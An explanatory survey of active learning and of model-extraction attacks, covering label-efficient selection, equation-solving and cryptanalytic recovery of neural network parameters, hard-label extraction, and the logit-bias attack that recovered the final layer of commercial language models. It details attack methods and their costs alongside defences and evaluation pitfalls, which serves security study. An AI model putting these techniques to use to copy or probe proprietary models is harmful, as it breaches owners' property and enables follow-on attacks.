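A learner can also run physical experiments to answer the queries it invents. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that studied yeast by choosing a mutant and a mixture of nutrients, running the experiment and recording whether the mutant grew. Its choices cut the cost of materials to a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and to a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random.

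### When random selection does as well

Noisy labels limit the gain from active learning. Let ν be the lowest error that any model of the student's type can reach, which is above zero if some labels are wrong or if no such model fits the data. Dasgupta cites a theorem that, for some distributions, any active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels to come within ε of that error. Passive learning needs on the order of dν/ε². If ν is 0.1, active learning therefore needs about a tenth as many labels however small ε becomes, rather than exponentially fewer.

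Noise near the boundary is especially harmful because most of an active learner's questions are about points there. If a labeller's mistakes are independent, repeating a question several times and taking the majority answer corrects most of them. Angluin and colleagues note that this doesn't help with persistent errors, where the labeller gives the same wrong answer each time the question is repeated, and an opponent can choose such errors deliberately.

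A poor initial student can also mislead the learner. Dasgupta gives an example in which the inputs form four groups along a line, and the two outer groups contain 90% of them. The first random sample will probably come entirely from the outer groups. The learner then places its threshold in one of the small inner groups and keeps asking about inputs there, so it never discovers that it labels the other inner group wrongly. Its error stays at 5% however many labels it requests, although another threshold would have an error of 2.5%. The mellow learner does not have this problem because its version space still contains thresholds on both sides of the neglected group.

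Even a mellow learner may gain nothing at first. Dasgupta tested one on a problem with 10 features, using an idealized setting that required knowledge of the best classifier. It did no better than passive learning until the error had fallen to about 8%. After 50 labels, it reached an error of about 5%, which passive learning reached only after about 500. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) trained neural networks to estimate properties of blood flow. Random selection was best with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training samples, but the active methods were significantly better with 64 and 128.

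Active learning can work well with neural networks when labels are scarce. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) used uncertainty sampling to train a network on the properties of materials with a repeating structure. Averaged over 10 runs, the network needed 935 labels to match the accuracy of one trained on 2,500 random examples.

However, the result can depend on the error measure. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) reports tests on the design of a car part. Active selection with about 76,000 labels gave a mean squared error of 0.0164, compared with 0.0260 for the best random sample, which had 60,000. But its mean absolute error was higher, at 0.0628 compared with 0.0503. Since squaring gives large errors more weight, active selection probably prevented some of the worst errors but caused more small ones.

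Comparisons with random selection also need repeated runs. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the results of random selection vary by up to 13% between studies that use the same data and settings. If a study runs random selection only once and draws a poor sample, the active method could look better than it is.

For language models, the pool consists of prompts or complete training examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested published selection methods on pools of millions of examples, and many did worse than random selection. One method, RDS, did better, even after the researchers accounted for the computation it used.

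*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five methods that select fine-tuning examples by difficulty. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. For most methods, including random selection, accuracy stopped improving by the time the student had trained on half the data, so much of the data was redundant.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The active learner selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers that the model itself scored very differently. It gained little or nothing over random selection in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times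 as long.

Active selection did help with Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. In one setting, random selection reduced its average score on general benchmarks by 9.55 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection otherwise does well because answers written by the current model are already informative. They tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The result may not apply to other methods, because this one favours pairs on which the model has a clear preference, whereas ordinary uncertainty sampling favours pairs on which the preference is weak.

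The strongest recent evidence for careful selection comes from reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) studied GRPO, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Training on the hardest 10% of problems improved performance by up to 47%, while training on easy problems improved it by 3–15%.

In GRPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns nothing from some prompts. If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, none is above average and the model doesn't change. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight attempts will all succeed. If it solves a problem half the time, the chance that all eight get the same score is below 1%. Problems of medium difficulty should therefore be the most useful at first. The hardest ones may be more useful over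 a whole training run because the model soon solves the others every time.

Directly measuring how often a model fails on a problem requires the correct answer, which may be one of the labels that active learning is meant to avoid collecting. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) proposes a method that needs no correct answers. The model starts to answer each prompt in an unlabelled pool. The learner computes a score from the entropy of the opening tokens, then keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to its budget.

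## What counts as a successful copy in model extraction

People extract models for different reasons, and a copy that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Task performance, the usual measure of a student model in distillation and active learning, is therefore not enough to judge an extracted copy.

### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction through an experiment with four steps:

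1. A server holds a secret teacher f*, which belongs to a publicly known class of models F, such as all linear classifiers with d features.
2. The attacker knows F but not f*. The attacker sends at most q queries, one after another, and receives f*(x) for each input x.
3. The attacker outputs a student f̂.
4. The attempt succeeds if Err(f̂) ≤ ε, where Err is a measure of error fixed in advance.

An attacker has an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if they succeed with probability at least γ, whichever teacher in F the server holds. The probability comes from the attacker's own random choices. For example, if Err is the distance between the student's threshold and the teacher's, binary search for a threshold between 0 and 1 is an extraction attack with ε = 1/1,024, q = 10 and γ = 1.

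The definition doesn't require training, so it also covers methods that compute the teacher's parameters directly. It applies with or without the owner's consent, so the owner's engineers could run the same experiment.

Success against every teacher in the class can be very hard to achieve. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe networks of width 3k whose output is zero on all but at most 1 in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each feature can take. In the worst case, an attacker needs on the order of p^k queries to find the exceptions. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so with k = 4 this is about 4.3 billion queries. But if Err is the fraction of all inputs on which student and teacher disagree, a student that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 in 4.3 billion without making any queries. Whether such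 a network is practically impossible or trivial to copy therefore depends on how success is measured.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals, and later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) uses the same categories:

| Goal | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The highest possible probability that f̂(x) = y, where y is the true label of an input x from the task |
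| Fidelity | The highest possible probability that f̂(x) = f*(x), for inputs x from a chosen distribution |
| Functional equivalence | f̂(x) = f*(x) for every possible input x |

Recovering the teacher's parameters exactly as the owner stored them would be an even stricter standard, but an attacker can't do this from answers alone. The owner could, for instance, reorder the neurons in a layer without changing any answer.

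To see how the goals differ, take a spam filter that classifies 900 of 1,000 ordinary emails correctly, and three invented students:

| Student | Correct on ordinary emails | Agrees with teacher on ordinary emails | Agrees with teacher on random strings of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 60 of the teacher's mistakes and makes 10 new ones | 95% | 93% | 70% |
| Gives the teacher's answer to every possible message | 90% | 100% | 100% |
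| Gives the teacher's answer to ordinary emails only | 90% | 100% | 70% |

The student that corrects mistakes has the highest task accuracy and the lowest fidelity. Any student that is 95% accurate must disagree with this teacher on at least 5% of the emails. The student that copies every answer is functionally equivalent to the teacher, so it can't be more accurate than the teacher. The student that copies the teacher only on ordinary emails scores just as well as the full copy on an ordinary test set, and only tests on unusual inputs can tell the two apart.

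Real student models show the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on held-out test data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random. After 1,112 queries to a small neural network, their student agreed with it on 98.2% of the test data but only 94.3% of the random inputs. After 11,125 queries, it agreed on more than 99.9% of both.

Jagielski and colleagues found a much larger gap when they trained students on a teacher's answers about Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The students agreed with the teacher on 93.4% of test images but on only 60.2% of random images. On adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them, agreement was 67.1%. Giving the students the teacher's initial parameters and order of training data raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processors.

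They concluded that training can't produce a truly high-fidelity copy. Their figure isn't a general ceiling, though, because students in the same paper reached 97.6% agreement with a classifier of house numbers, and the small LeNet student that Stanton and colleagues trained exceeded 99%. But high agreement on a test set doesn't guarantee agreement on every input, which functional equivalence requires.

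Most distillers want task accuracy, even though their training loss rewards agreement with the teacher. Active learners who use streams or pools want fidelity on naturally occurring inputs, if they treat the teacher's answers as correct. Query synthesis is closer to functional equivalence when error is measured by comparing the two models' parameters.

### Attackers who need the teacher's mistakes

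An attacker who wants to avoid paying for a model only needs the copy to be accurate on the task, and any mistakes it reproduces from the original make it less valuable. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft and contrast it with reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original.

One such attack uses adversarial examples. The attacker uses the student's parameters to calculate a small change to an input that will fool the student, then sends the altered input to the teacher. This works when the two models make the same mistakes on altered inputs, so fidelity on ordinary inputs may not be enough. When Jagielski and colleagues tried it with near-exact copies of small networks, every adversarial example they made for a copy also fooled the original.

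Other attacks target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data, which is easier if the student closely reproduces the teacher's confidence in each answer. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training examples looked like. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces directly from the teacher would have taken about 800,000 queries, while copying the model first took 41,216. They had only a tenth as many equations as unknown parameters, so the copy wasn't exact, but its probabilities were within about 0.001 of the teacher's, and the faces reconstructed from it looked the same as those from the original model.

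### Solving for the parameters of a linear model

A linear regression with d features computes f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, so it has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each real-valued answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns. With two features, three answers are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 6 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | a₀ + 2a₁ + a₂ = 9 |
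| (1, 3) | 2 | a₀ + a₁ + 3a₂ = 2 |

Subtracting the top equation from the middle one gives a₁ = 3. Subtracting it from the bottom one gives 2a₂ = −4, so a₂ = −2, and therefore a₀ = 5. The attacker can now predict the teacher's answer to any input, however different that input is from the three queries.

The general method needs d + 1 queries whose vectors (1, x₁, …, x_d) are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet this condition. With only d answers, infinitely many models would still fit. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that, in the terms of the extraction experiment, this is an attack with ε = 0, q = d + 1 and γ = 1.

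The calculation with the spam filter's soft labels used the same method. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that copying one of their logistic regressions this way would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training on more examples gives the owner no extra protection.

Equation solving calculates the target model's parameters instead of generalizing from a sample, so it isn't statistical learning. The queries don't have to resemble real inputs, and once the attacker has enough equations to determine the parameters, the copy has zero error on every input.

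Equation solving isn't distillation either, because the equations are valid only if the student has the same form as the teacher, whereas a distiller can give the student a smaller architecture. If the teacher in the example also had a term for x₁x₂, the three equations would still have a solution, but it would be wrong for most inputs. The teacher's answers must also be precise, since an error in an answer causes an error in the parameters.

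The boundary is less sharp for more complicated models. For logistic regression with more than two classes, the equations are nonlinear and have no closed-form solution, so Tramèr and colleagues solved them by minimizing a loss, much as a distiller would. With a suitable penalty on large parameters, this loss has a single minimum, so the method still finds the right parameters. For neural networks, it may stop at a local minimum, where the student fits the target model's answers imperfectly.

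### Finding the bends in a ReLU network

The structure of some neural networks allows exact recovery. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The whole network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches between on and off. The slope of the output changes abruptly at inputs where a neuron switches, which are called critical points.

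Suppose one neuron in a network with a single hidden layer contributes 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 6) to the output. The input (2, 0) is a critical point because the sum inside the brackets is zero there. An attacker who has found this point can recover the neuron as follows:

1. Measure how much the output's slope changes at the point along each feature. The change is 2 × 3 = 6 along x₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 along x₂. The other neurons don't affect these figures because they don't switch at this point.
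2. Take the ratio, which shows that the weight on x₁ is three times the size of the weight on x₂.
3. Measure the change along the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ increase together. It is 4, not 8, so the two weights have opposite signs and must be proportional to 3 and −1.
4. Use the fact that the sum is zero at (2, 0) to find the constant, −6.

The attacker can't separate the outgoing weight, 2, from the incoming ones, but doesn't need to, because doubling the incoming weights and constant and halving the outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. The neuron's overall sign is a more serious problem. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by z, a linear function, so they produce the same bend. The attacker therefore knows where the neuron switches but not on which side it is active.

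Jagielski and colleagues found critical points, where the output bends, by following a straight line through the input space. If the output bends once between two points, the bend lies where the straight segments from the two ends meet. The attacker can confirm this with a query at that position instead of a long binary search. The researchers then determined the signs with further queries and solved for the output layer by least squares. The copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters agreed with the originals on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, copied with about 1.2 million queries, agreement was 99.98%.

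Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to deeper networks. The attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs and treats the remaining layers as a shallower network, then repeats the process. The paper likens this to breaking a cipher by choosing messages to encrypt, with the parameters in the role of the secret key. Its measure of success is (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, which requires the two outputs to differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. With δ = 0, the results include:

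| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

To get this precision, the attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive complete outputs calculated with 64-bit arithmetic. The signs also limited the size of the networks, because the 2020 attack generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

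Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to determine the signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of neurons. The attacker makes small changes to the input that strongly affect one neuron. The ReLU blocks the change if the neuron is off; otherwise, the change usually reaches the output. In most layers, 200 such tests were enough to determine a neuron's sign.

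The demonstration used an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters. A 256-core computer found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. The demonstration covered only the signs, so it wasn't a complete extraction of a network that size.

### Exact recovery from hard labels

An attacker who receives only hard labels can't measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) claims the first functionally equivalent extraction in this setting, for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. None of these networks had more than four hidden neurons, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. A few neurons can have many parameters because each has one weight per input, so two neurons that each receive 1,024 inputs have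 2,048 weights.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues instead follow the decision boundary, the surface where the teacher's label changes. The boundary is flat where no neuron switches and usually bends where one does, so the bends reveal some of the critical points. They report extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and claim that the number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial.

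Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim for deeper networks. The attack assumes that the attacker can find a bend for every neuron that matters. In their experiments with trained networks, some neurons were on for practically every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. Neurons that are always off don't hinder the attack, but a single neuron that is almost always on can stop it, because it contributes to every later layer and the attacker doesn't know its weights.

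The earlier papers treated always-on neurons as rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their networks after training. Ito and colleagues propose recovering the missing information from bends that next-layer neurons cause. The copy then matches the teacher as long as the always-on and always-off neurons stay in their usual state. This is slightly weaker than functional equivalence, but exceptions should be extremely rare.

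*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) combines this technique with a new way to find signs. It reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 neurons wide. The copies agreed with their teachers on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise. The teachers were trained to classify pictures of digits and clothing, so agreement on noise is weak evidence of how often the copies would match them on ordinary pictures.

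### The final layer of production language models

These attacks don't carry over directly to large language models, because most are transformers, which apply softmax inside their layers and so aren't piecewise linear. But their last step is linear. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this to recover one layer of commercial models.

The final layer multiplies a list of h internal values by a matrix W to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, while h may be only one or two thousand. An attacker who collects the logits for more than h varied prompts will find that only h of the lists are linearly independent, which reveals h.

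The same lists also determine W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. A model with final matrix WG, whose internal values are multiplied by G⁻¹, would give identical logits, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two models by querying them.

The services returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but they let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. With a large enough bias, the attacker could push any token into the top few, read its log-probability, and subtract the bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the full list of logits.

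The researchers extracted the final matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One defence the paper suggests is preventing customers from combining a bias with log-probabilities in the same request.

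The recovered layer can't answer a prompt by itself, so task accuracy and fidelity don't apply to it. The attack succeeded in that it revealed parameters and a dimension the company had kept secret.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Most published attacks train a student instead of solving for parameters, and their results depend heavily on what the attacker starts with. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* examines 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another, because the papers differ in so many respects:

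| Condition | Variation between papers |
|---|---|
| Attacker's data | The teacher's own kind of data, related images, unrelated images, or no real images |
| Teacher's answers | Hard labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients |
| Student's architecture | The same as the teacher's or different |
| Query limit | From thousands of queries to a million or more |
| Measure of success | Accuracy, fidelity, or the share of adversarial examples that also fool the teacher |

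Few of the papers state explicitly what their attacker knows and can do, and some of those few test a different attacker from the one they describe. A quarter of the combinations of conditions appear in only one or two papers.

*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* considers whether the student starts from a model already trained on other images, a condition that it says earlier work had overlooked. It repeated an attack called Knockoff Nets with 10,000 queries to a teacher that was 78.4% accurate. A student that started from parameters trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, reached 78.1% accuracy, while the same architecture with random initial parameters reached 20.1%. Much of the apparent success therefore came from the public model that the attacker started with.

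The student's architecture can have a similar effect. In another experiment in the same paper, the attacker queried a clothing classifier with white noise. A student with the teacher's architecture reached 62.6% accuracy, while a simpler student reached 23.6% and a larger one 25.1%.

Fidelity figures also need a baseline. Stanton and colleagues, for example, used students of an unrelated teacher. If two models each classify 90% of inputs correctly on a two-class task, they will agree on 82% of inputs even if their mistakes are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A fidelity of 82% would then be no evidence that the student had copied any of the teacher's mistakes.

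Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on what the attacker could have done without it. Jagielski and colleagues queried an image classifier that was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet. Their best student model, trained on the classifier's answers for about a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures, was a poor copy, with an accuracy of 64.5%. They still counted the attack as a success because the same training method with ImageNet's own labels gave only 62.5%.

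## The argument that model extraction is active learning

The attacker in the extraction experiment acts much like a query-synthesis learner. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that the two are similar enough that any query-synthesis algorithm can be turned into an attack.

### Observation 1 and its proof

The query complexity of a query-synthesis learner, q(ε, δ), is the number of queries it needs to output a student with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever teacher in the class F it faces. Observation 1 in their paper is then:

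*If a query-synthesis learner for F has query complexity q(ε, δ), there is an ε-extraction attack against F with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.*

The proof is short:

1. The attacker runs the learner's algorithm and sends each of its queries to the server.
2. The server returns f*(x), just as the oracle would, so the algorithm behaves exactly as it would with the oracle.
3. After at most q(ε, δ) queries, the algorithm outputs a student whose error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the definition of a successful attack.

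The argument wouldn't work for stream-based or pool-based learners, because they also need a supply of naturally occurring inputs, which an attacker may not have.

The proof does little more than change the names, but the result lets security researchers use theorems from learning theory. For example, learning theorists already had a query-synthesis algorithm for decision trees in which each branch tests whether some set of input bits has an even or odd sum. The algorithm uses a number of queries polynomial in the number of bits, the size of the tree and 1/ε. By Observation 1, an attacker who sees only the tree's final answers can copy it with the same number of queries.

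Security research has in turn encouraged theoretical work. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, cite extraction attacks as a new reason to study how to learn ReLU networks from queries. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms covered only two-layer networks, and only with Gaussian inputs or linearly independent weights. Daniely and Granot replaced these conditions with milder ones and extended the result to many three-layer networks.

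### What the proof takes for granted

The attacker must be able to send any input and get an answer. Most prediction services come close to allowing this, but the form of input they require can limit the attacker. Some classifiers first convert an input into a longer list of derived features, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an algorithm working with those features may query a combination that no real input produces. Other learning algorithms need a different type of answer. One of Angluin's also requires a check of whether a proposed model is correct, which none of the services that Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined provides.

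The answers must also be truthful, which an owner who alters or withholds them can prevent.

The attacker must know the class F, and the teacher must belong to it. A company may disclose that its model is a logistic regression, but the architecture of a commercial neural network is often secret. If the attacker fits a halfspace to a decision tree's answers, there may be no halfspace with an error below ε, in which case Observation 1 gives no guarantee.

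In practice, a student may copy a teacher almost as well with a different architecture as with the same one. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only hard labels. After 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 student agreed with a ResNet-34 teacher on 82.5% of test images, while a student with the teacher's architecture agreed on 78.7%. After 45,000 queries, the figures were 93.4% and 93.5%.

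A bigger limitation is that Observation 1 only converts an existing learner into an attack, and that learner must need few enough queries to be practical. The result doesn't show that such a learner exists for deep image classifiers, although *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites it in support of copying them by query synthesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues themselves say that the effect of a query is very complicated to analyse for deep networks.

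Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof about copying deep networks with random parameters. It shows that algorithms that use only noisy averages of the data, such as gradient descent, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth to make a high-fidelity copy, though trained networks may be easier to copy than random ones.

Finally, Observation 1 measures an attack's efficiency only by its number of queries. Fees don't always depend on that number. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' price list, Amazon charged $0.0001 for each online prediction and Microsoft $0.0005, but Google charged by the hour for each machine. Computing time can also matter more than fees. According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the 2020 attack on ReLU networks needed an exponential amount of time but only a polynomial number of queries, so it was already efficient by the standard of Observation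 1.

### Answers that no ordinary labeller gives

Chandrasekaran and colleagues go further at one point and call extraction "equivalent" to active learning by query synthesis. This is true under their definition, in which the server returns only a label, because the attacker then has the same powers as the learner. But many real services returned more. A price list in their paper shows that Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores for neural networks and, for decision trees, identified the leaf where the computation ended.

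Tramèr and colleagues used those leaf identifiers in an attack called path finding. The attacker sends inputs, some with features missing, and works out the tree's structure from the leaves they reach. A person labelling emails provides nothing comparable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to copy the same kinds of trees from labels alone, using importance-weighted active learning, which decides at random whether to query each input but favours inputs whose labels could change the student. They needed the following numbers of queries:

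| Data set | Path finding with leaf identifiers | Active learning with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 18,323 | 244,188 |
| GSS (happiness survey) | 18,907 | 254,892 |
| Iris (flowers) | 246 | 361 |
| Steak (survey of preferences) | 5,205 | 1,334 |

The active learner needed fewer queries only on the steak survey, where its student was 73.1% accurate and the teacher 52.1%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 21% of the test inputs, which makes the student a poor copy of the teacher.

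Some interfaces also return explanations, such as a map of the parts of a picture that most influenced the prediction. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, students learn even more from explanations than from probabilities.

Counting anything the server returns as a label would preserve the equivalence between model extraction and active learning, and the formal definitions allow this because they accept real-valued answers. But the equivalence would then be of little help in choosing an attack, because most active-learning methods and theorems concern labels from a small set of classes. When a linear model returns real values, the attacker does better to solve equations than to use these methods.

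### Halfspaces and kernel SVMs

To test whether active learning algorithms can extract models in practice, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained halfspace classifiers on public data and attacked them using only hard labels. Their algorithm approximates the set of weight vectors that fit every label received so far, then generates an input that should shrink this set quickly.

Their largest halfspace had 64 features and classified handwritten digits. After 900 queries, the student's weight vector was within 10⁻⁴ of the teacher's, with both scaled to length 1. At Amazon's price, the queries cost $0.09. The algorithm took less than two minutes on every halfspace they tried.

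This is close to the best possible result for hard labels. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and specifying 64 weights to one part in 10,000 takes about 64 × log₂(10,000), or 850 bits, so an attacker needs at least about 850 queries. If the server instead returns the real value that the classifier computes, equation solving needs only d + 1 = 65 queries, which would cost less than a cent.

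The same paper also tested Lowd and Meek's older procedure, which changes one feature at a time. On the digits, the procedure used 1,879 queries and ended at a distance of 0.665. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, a student at that distance would misclassify about 22% of them, compared with 0.003% at a distance of 10⁻⁴. Real inputs aren't spread so evenly, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that this distance often has no direct relation to error on real data. Lowd and Meek didn't design their procedure to minimize this distance.

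The researchers then attacked kernel support vector machines (SVMs), which can have curved boundaries. A kernel SVM classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples. The adaptive retraining method of Tramèr and colleagues searched along lines for points near the boundary, with a query at every step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead applied uncertainty sampling to randomly generated inputs, scoring them with the current student and querying only the one whose score was closest to zero.

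| Data set | Queries, adaptive retraining | Accuracy | Queries, new method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The paper reports a 5- to 224-fold improvement, although its figures for Adult give 227. Without Adult, the range is 5- to 11-fold. On the other three data sets, the new method was 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate, so some of the saving came from stopping with a less accurate student model. Both methods choose their queries adaptively, so the comparison shows that one selection rule outperforms the other but doesn't measure how much either gains over random queries.

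### The teacher as a labelling service

Halfspaces and small SVMs suit query synthesis because a few parameters determine the model's output on every input, so even a bizarre input can reveal something about its output on ordinary ones. *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, argues that attacks on larger models, by contrast, succeed mainly because the attacker already has in-distribution data, which the teacher merely labels.

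The paper illustrates the difference with a classifier whose boundary is the line y = αx. Suppose all realistic inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, an attacker can find α with unrealistic inputs. If the boundary bends once on each side of the range, the attacker must estimate five parameters instead of one, and queries from outside reveal little about the boundary inside it. An attacker who doesn't know which range is realistic has to explore the whole input space.

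To measure the effect on real models, Shafran and colleagues gave attackers a random share of the teacher's own training inputs. One teacher classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The other was trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Both returned full probabilities. Attackers who queried only their share of the training inputs got these accuracies:

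| Share of training inputs | CIFAR-10 student | MNLI student |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Other attackers added unrelated inputs, such as random pixels or pictures of house numbers, until they had made as many queries as there were training examples. On CIFAR-10, these inputs improved performance by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% for an attacker with half.

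The researchers also replaced the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) with its hard labels, and then with the true labels from the data set. With in-distribution inputs, all three types of label gave nearly the same accuracy, and the student learned about equally fast. Soft labels helped mainly when the attacker had little suitable data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training inputs plus random images, soft labels raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10%, they raised it only from 81.31% to 82.56%.

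Oliynyk and colleagues provide independent evidence, because they varied both the source of the images and the method of choosing them. Their students were ResNet-18 networks already trained on ImageNet, and the teacher, which returned only hard labels, was 93.6% accurate. CINIC-10 is a separate collection with the same ten classes, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced the artificial pictures. The students' accuracies were:

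| Source of the images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random selection | 82.3% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| CINIC-10, random selection | 71.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Artificial, random selection | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Artificial, active learning | 68.3% | 78.5% | – |

With 10,000 queries, switching from artificial pictures to CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, while active learning raised it by 5. Across the study's three teachers, active learning changed accuracy on artificial pictures by −2 to +5 points. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the methods for choosing queries added 0.3 to 2.2 points at budgets of up to 20,000 queries.

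Shafran and colleagues also use the link with active learning to question some published attacks. If attackers could copy complex models with about a thousand queries, active learners could use the same methods to train accurate models from very few labels. But the best active-learning methods they cite improve CIFAR-10 results by at most 7% when the learner labels 5% of the data. They conclude that the impressive attacks mostly benefited from good data. This reasoning applies only to attackers who want task accuracy and receive much the same information as an active learner. There is no reason to expect an attack that solves equations from real-valued outputs to help someone who is paying for human labels.

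### Teachers altered on unfamiliar inputs

The experiments with added inputs left a question open, because unrelated pictures clearly helped attackers who had little data. Shafran and colleagues suspected that this happened only because a teacher's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs reveals its behaviour on familiar ones. To test this, they built altered teachers that break the connection. For each query, an altered teacher does the following:

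1. It computes the original teacher's answer at temperature 2 and checks the probability of the top class.
2. If that probability is above a threshold, it treats the input as familiar and returns the original teacher's answer.
3. Otherwise, it finds the closest of several reference points, five for each class, and returns a realistic-looking answer for a different class that the researchers assigned to that point.

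Similar unfamiliar inputs therefore tend to get the same wrong class, so the false answers are hard to filter out as noise during training. Students did learn some of them, since they matched the false answers more often than the 10% expected by chance.

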